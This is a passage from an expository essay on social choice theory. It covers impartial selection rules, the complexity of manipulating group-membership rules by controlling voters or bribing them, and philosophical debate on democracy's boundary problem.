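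Lotteries do better. Suppose a coin toss for each person decides whether they are a judge or a candidate, and the candidate with the most votes from judges wins. The most popular person is a candidate half the time, and on average half their supporters are then judges, so the winner has on average at least a quarter of the highest total. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, raise this to a half. This is the best possible, as an example with two people who nominate each other shows. One of them, say Alice, wins at most half the time. If she withdraws her vote for Bob, she is the only person with a vote, but she still wins at most half the time because her own vote cannot affect her chance of winning.

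Allowing more than one winner also helps. *Impartial nomination correspondences* (Tamura and Ohseto, 2014) introduced *plurality with runners-up*, under which those with the most votes win. If a single leader is ahead by one vote, a runner-up who nominated the leader also wins. That runner-up could have tied for first by voting for someone else, so the rule removes the incentive to do so. *Optimal Impartial Correspondences* (2023) notes that the rule satisfies suitable versions of both guarantees when everyone nominates one person. A flexible number of winners suits an honorary title, which costs little to award but loses its value if unqualified people receive it.

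Later work adds constraints and outside information. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, allow only some sets of winners, as when a committee may have at most two members from each department. When removing a winner never breaks the limits, as in this example, they guarantee a quarter of the highest total number of nominations that a permitted set receives. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, give the rule a prediction of who will receive the most nominations. With one winner and one nomination each, their rule selects a most-nominated person if the prediction is right and still guarantees half the maximum if it is wrong. When up to k people can win, the guarantee approaches 100% for a correct prediction and about 63% for a wrong one as k grows.

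Olckers and Walsh (2024) survey manipulation in peer assessment and report that most of the theory concerns impartial rules, though another approach rewards truthful reports. Impartiality removes only one motive for lying, the desire to win. Holzman and Moulin assume that people do not care who wins if they lose, but real candidates have friends and rivals. If people may have any preferences about the winner and at least three candidates can win, then by a theorem of Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, only a dictatorship makes honesty the best policy for everyone.

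## Who gets a say in deciding who belongs

Every rule so far starts from a fixed society whose members judge one another, and the choice of that society can by itself determine who belongs. In the five-person example with s = t = 2, A, B and D belong, and E stays out because nobody else names E. Suppose a sixth person, F, joins the society and names only E, while nobody names F, not even F. E now has the two votes the rule requires and gets in, although none of the original five has changed their mind. Under majority rule, B belongs before F joins, with three votes out of five, but not afterwards, with three out of six.

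### Outsiders who choose the judges

Yang and Dimitrov study an outsider who knows everybody's opinions and wants certain people, the targets, to become members. The outsider cannot change any opinions but can change the society in one of three ways:

- *adding* up to k people from a pool of potential judges
- *removing* up to k people who are not targets
- *splitting* the society into two parts, each of which applies the rule to its own people, after which those selected in either part judge each other in a final round.

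The quotas stay the same throughout. *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025) surveys this kind of interference in voting, fair division, matching and group identification.

Under the liberal rule all three methods fail, because each target's own opinion alone decides whether they belong. This holds for targets who are in the society from the start. An outsider who cares about the make-up of the whole group can still change it by bringing in newcomers who claim membership.

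Under the other consent rules, adding people helps claimants who lack supporters only if s is greater than 1, because when s = 1 every claimant is already in. Adding people cannot help those who deny belonging, because it never reduces the number of people who count them out.

The effect of removing people or splitting the society depends on t, because these moves cannot give a claimant more supporters but can take away people who agree with a denier. If t = 1, a denier's own word is enough to stay out. If t is higher, the outsider can make people members against their will. Suppose that t = 2 and all three people in a society agree that none of them belongs. If the outsider puts person 1 in a part alone, only one person there judges that person 1 is out, so person 1 reaches the final round. In the other part, both people reject themselves and each other, so they drop out. Person 1 is then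 the only judge in the final round and becomes the only member. An outsider might want this when membership carries a duty, such as paying a tax.

### Why "hard" is weak protection

The outsider still has to work out whom to add or remove. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The hard problems here are *NP-hard*, which means that an easy method for one of them would yield easy methods for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

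Deciding whom to remove is easy when t = 2. A target who denies belonging then gets in only if nobody else rejects them, so the outsider must remove everyone outside the target list who rejects any such target. This leaves only one plan to check. When t = 3, each of these targets can get in with one other person still rejecting them, so the outsider has to choose whom to keep, and the problem becomes hard.

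Choosing which people to add is computationally hard whenever s is 2 or more. Suppose s = 2 and 30 targets claim membership without any supporters. The outsider can add ten people from a pool of 30, each of whom names three targets. To get every target into the group, those ten must name all 30 between them, with no overlap. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten people from 30, which a computer can check. With 300 targets, a pool of 300 and room for 100, the number of choices has 82 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

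Such worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every table of opinions, but the table the outsider faces may be simple. The problem can become manageable in several ways.

- *A looser budget.* The outsider can keep adding whoever names the most targets that still lack a supporter. By a standard result on covering problems, this takes at most 18 people in the example if ten would have been enough. The difficulty lies in getting by with exactly ten.
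- *Few targets.* With three targets, the people in the pool differ in only eight relevant ways, so the outsider just has to decide how many of each type to add. Yang and Dimitrov use this idea to show that adding and removing become tractable under consent rules when the target list is short. Splitting remains hard for some consent rules even with a single target.
- *Orderly opinions.* Yang and Dimitrov (2022), in *Group Control for Procedural Rules*, report that control problems which are hard for consent rules in general become easy when people can be arranged in a row so that everyone names an unbroken stretch of it. This could happen if people on a political spectrum each accept those close to them.

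The model also assumes that the outsider knows the whole table, which is rare in practice. But a real outsider may be content to improve the odds of success. Immunity is therefore much better protection than computational hardness, and only the liberal rule is immune to all three methods.

### Control under recursive rules

The liberal-start rule is immune to removing people and to splitting the society, because if no chain of votes leads from a claimant to a target in the whole society, none does in any part of it. Adding people can create new chains, but finding the best people to add is hard.

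The consensus-start rule is more vulnerable to an outsider who removes people. Suppose that a and b name themselves and each other, while c names nobody. Nobody is named by everyone, so the group is empty, but without c it is {a, b}. The outsider can easily find out whether removing people works by checking, for each person in turn, whether removing everyone who does not name that person is within the limit on removals and gets the targets in.

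Yang and Dimitrov's first paper left open two questions about recursive rules. One was whether the problem of adding people becomes tractable when there are few targets, and in 2022 they proved that it does for both rules. For the consensus start, their method guesses one person whom everybody in the final society will name, discards everyone in the pool who does not name that person, and then finds the network of votes that reaches all the targets while adding the fewest people. The running time roughly doubles with each additional target.

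They also examined societies in which everyone's list is an unbroken stretch of a row. Under the consensus start, the group is then also an unbroken stretch, so the outsider only has to get the two outermost targets in, which is easy. Under the liberal start, adding remains hard. If the people left off each list form an unbroken stretch instead, adding is easy under both rules.

The other open question was whether splitting is hard under the consensus-start rule. Junker (2022) still listed it as open in *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification*, and no solution seems to have appeared since.

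### Paying people to change their opinions

In later papers, the outsider leaves the society as it is and bribes people instead. How hard this is depends on what a bribe buys. If the outsider pays for each opinion individually, consent rules offer no protection. Each target's status depends on one column of the table, so the outsider can find the cheapest change for each target separately and add up the costs. If the outsider pays per person and can rewrite that person's whole list, one bribe may help many targets at once. Choosing whom to bribe is then a covering problem again, and generally hard.

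Junker corrects an earlier claim that bribing people is always easy when t = 1. It is easy when s is fixed but hard when s can grow with the society. Once the outsider has bribed the targets who deny belonging, s people who name every target provide enough support, so it is enough to try every set of up to s people. With 1,000 people and s = 3, there are about 166 million sets of three.

For the recursive rules it is the other way round. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues show in *Fine-Grained View on Bribery for Group Identification* that finding the cheapest bribes is easy when the outsider pays per person, even if the outsider also wants to keep certain people out. If the outsider only wants to get people in, one bribe is always enough under the liberal start, since the bribed person can claim membership and name all the targets. When paying per opinion, the outsider can always persuade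 each target to claim membership, but finding out whether something cheaper works is hard, because one changed opinion may admit an intermediary who already names several targets.

*Microbribery in Group Identification* (Erdélyi and Yang, 2026) also considers an outsider who wants the group to consist of exactly the targets. Paying per opinion is then easy under all these rules. The outsider can no longer use non-targets as intermediaries, because they would become members themselves, so it is enough to cut the links to non-targets and repair those among the targets.

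| What the outsider does | Liberal rule | Other consent rules | Consensus start | Liberal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds people | impossible | impossible if s = 1, otherwise hard | hard | hard |
| Removes people | impossible | impossible if t = 1, easy if t = 2, hard if t ≥ 3 | easy | impossible |
| Splits the society | impossible | impossible if t = 1, otherwise hard | open | impossible |
| Pays per person | easy | easy if t = 1 and s is fixed, otherwise hard | easy | easy |
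| Pays per opinion | easy | easy | hard | hard |
| Pays per opinion for an exact group | easy | easy | easy | easy |

Boehmer and colleagues concede that the story about a briber may be questionable, and suggest reading the cost of a bribe as a measure of how secure a person's status is. In the five-person example with s = t = 2, four other people would have to change their opinion of A to reverse the result for A. The number is three for C, two for B, and one each for D and E. A society could use such numbers to decide which cases to review.

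### A vote on who may vote

These papers assume we know who should be in the society, and they treat a change in the set of judges as an attack on it. Political philosophers ask who should be in the society in the first place. Suppose a country has 1,000 voters, 400 of whom live in one region. Of those 400, 300 want the region to become independent, while the other 100 and everyone elsewhere want it to stay. A vote of the whole country rejects independence by 700 to 300, but a vote of the region alone approves it by 300 to 100. Both are majority decisions, so majority rule does not determine which of them counts.

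Frederick Whelan named this the *boundary problem* in a 1983 essay and concluded that democracy cannot solve it. A vote on who may vote needs voters, and choosing those voters by another vote raises the same question. In Whelan's view, democratic procedures presuppose a group that something else, such as history, force or agreement, has already defined.

In the 1940s, the economist Joseph Schumpeter accepted that every people could define itself. The democratic theorist Robert Dahl objected that a small ruling party could then call its rule democratic as long as its members voted among themselves. If that is absurd, democratic ideals must imply something about who belongs in the electorate. Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2005), therefore separates democracy as a method of decision from democracy as an ideal. Whelan's regress affects the method, but the ideal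 may still imply who ought to have a say, even if no vote has established it.

#### Everyone whose interests are affected

Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the reason to give neighbours or compatriots a common vote is that their interests are usually linked. If so, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a vote on it, wherever they live.

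But who is affected depends on what the voters decide. Suppose a rich country votes on sending aid abroad and decides against it. If only the actual effects of a change count, the people who would have received the aid were not affected, so the outcome of the vote would justify having excluded them. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He accepts that this gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, and takes it as an argument for something like world government or, failing that, for limits on what states may do to outsiders without compensating them.

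Robert Nozick had raised a different objection in 1974. If four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects them all, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Being affected does not give someone a say in a matter that belongs to another person. Self-identification upholds this claim, and the affected-interests principle cannot explain it without a prior account of which matters are personal.

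Another difficulty is that people have unequal stakes. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey propose that people's power should be proportional to their stakes. A consent rule with low quotas crudely applies this to membership, because it gives the most weight to the person whose status is in question, who usually has the most to gain or lose.

#### Everyone who is subject to the laws

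In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl would include all adults who are subject to an association's binding decisions, except people passing through and those proved incapable of taking part. He argues that adults are generally the best judges of their own interests, and that rulers tend to neglect people without a vote. His rule gives a more manageable electorate than Goodin's principle and explains why long-term foreign residents have a strong claim to vote.

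The principle applies only where people are already subject to an authority. It can justify extending the vote within a state, but it cannot settle whether the region in the example should be a state of its own. The region's residents are subject to the laws of the whole country only because the boundary includes them. If an army annexed a neighbouring province, the principle would require only that its inhabitants be given the vote. Dahl recognised this and held that the democratic process presupposes that the unit is rightful.

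The principle may also include more people than its supporters intend. Arash Abizadeh argues in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state's border regime coerces foreigners as well as citizens, so foreigners too are entitled to a say in it. The political philosopher David Miller (not the Miller who studied the one-vote rules) replied in 2010 that keeping someone out of one country does not coerce them, because it closes one option and leaves others open. Goodin noted in 2016 that states also apply some of their laws to conduct abroad, so even this principle may extend well beyond a state's territory.

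In *Democracy's Domain* (2009), Miller holds that the right electorate also depends on what we expect of democracy. If democracy only has to protect people from those in power, being subject to that power may be enough to qualify for inclusion. If citizens are supposed to reason together and accept decisions that go against them, they also need mutual trust, some shared principles and the expectation of a common future. In a 2012 article on the boundary problem, Sarah Song similarly defends the territorial state as the unit that can secure political equality and solidarity. These arguments give existing communities a reason to stay together, but they can also count against admitting people whom the community distrusts without good reason.

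#### People who can act together

Christian List and Mathias Koenig-Archibugi take another approach in *Can There Be a Global Demos?* (2010). Their test is whether a collection of people, if democratically organised, could function as a group agent, forming reasonably coherent judgements and goals and acting on them. The people need not already share a culture or nationality, and institutions may help to create the capacity to act as a group. A worldwide electorate is therefore possible in principle, even if the world's population does not yet pass the test.

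The discursive dilemma can cause a collection of people to fail this test. Whether majority votes contradict each other depends on the questions and the pattern of opinions, so the same people might function as an agent on trade but not on migration. However, too many collections of people can pass. The region, the whole country, and a wealthy suburb that wanted to stop sharing its taxes could all function as agents. The test can rule out electorates that would not work, but choosing among the rest also requires a principle of inclusion.

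The principles give very different answers in the dispute over conversion in Israel. Under the affected-interests principle, converts abroad who hope to immigrate would have a say. Dahl's principle would include everyone living permanently under Israeli law, whether or not they are Jewish, and would leave out most Jews elsewhere. Kasher's proposal to ask the whole society therefore requires someone to decide first which of these groups is the society.

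### What the formal theory can contribute

Recursive rules and exclusive self-determination still need a society to start from, even though the idea behind both is that members decide who belongs. In the five-person example, Kasher's rule selects A, B, C and D. When F joins the society, nobody has everyone's vote any more, so the group is empty.

One could drop the starting society and ask only that a group's members, acting as the judges, select exactly themselves. Several groups can pass this test. Suppose that 1 and 2 each name {1, 2}, while 3 and 4 each name {3, 4}, as members of two rival churches might. With 1 and 2 as judges, majority rule selects {1, 2}. With 3 and 4 as judges, it selects {3, 4}. With all four as judges, it selects nobody, since everyone has only two votes out of four. Both churches pass the test, so it cannot settle which is the true one.

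Among consent rules with fixed quotas, only self-identification gives a person the same status in every society they might belong to. If s is above 1, new supporters can bring in someone who claims membership, and if t is above 1, new opponents can push out someone who denies being a member. Under self-identification, everyone judges only their own case, so a society doesn't have to decide who may judge, but it must still decide who may claim membership. If anyone in the world may, the group has no control over its size, which is a serious drawback when membership carries a right to immigrate or a share of common property.

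For other rules, one can still see where the choice of society matters by applying the rule to several plausible societies, such as a country's residents, its citizens, and its citizens together with a diaspora, and comparing the results. People who qualify under all of them belong whichever of these answers to the boundary problem is right. In the example with s = t = 2, A, B and D belong with or without F, and only E's status depends on whether F should have been asked.

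### Founding a constitution

In *In the Beginning There Were n Agents* (2021), Ben Abramowitz, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon study how a society with no rules can choose a rule for making decisions. This raises a regress like Whelan's, since the members seem to need a rule in order to choose one. The paper avoids this regress by starting from a simple agreement that everyone may approve or disapprove of each proposal, that the votes alone determine whether the society accepts it, and that the decision rule must satisfy certain axioms. From this agreement and simplifying assumptions about what the members want, the paper derives a rule that also specifies how the society can amend it, and so serves as a constitution.

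This is one way to settle how to decide, but it assumes we already know who decides, because the n agents are given at the start. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson propose a related condition in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule would defeat it in a vote held under the rule itself. Self-stability also depends on who the voters are, so a rule can lose it when people are added or removed, even if the rule stays the same.

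Shapiro and Talmon, with Ouri Poupko and Gal Shahaf, also studied how online communities can grow when one person may create many false identities, which is an easy way of adding judges. In their model, people vouch for each other, and a community can keep growing without its share of fakes increasing if the links of trust meet certain conditions. These conditions again require that fakes be sufficiently rare in the initial community.

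Founders can avoid the boundary problem if everyone bound by the rules agrees to join. A new club or online community can begin this way, since people who dislike its terms can stay out. But the founders of a country also bind residents who did not agree and children who were not asked.
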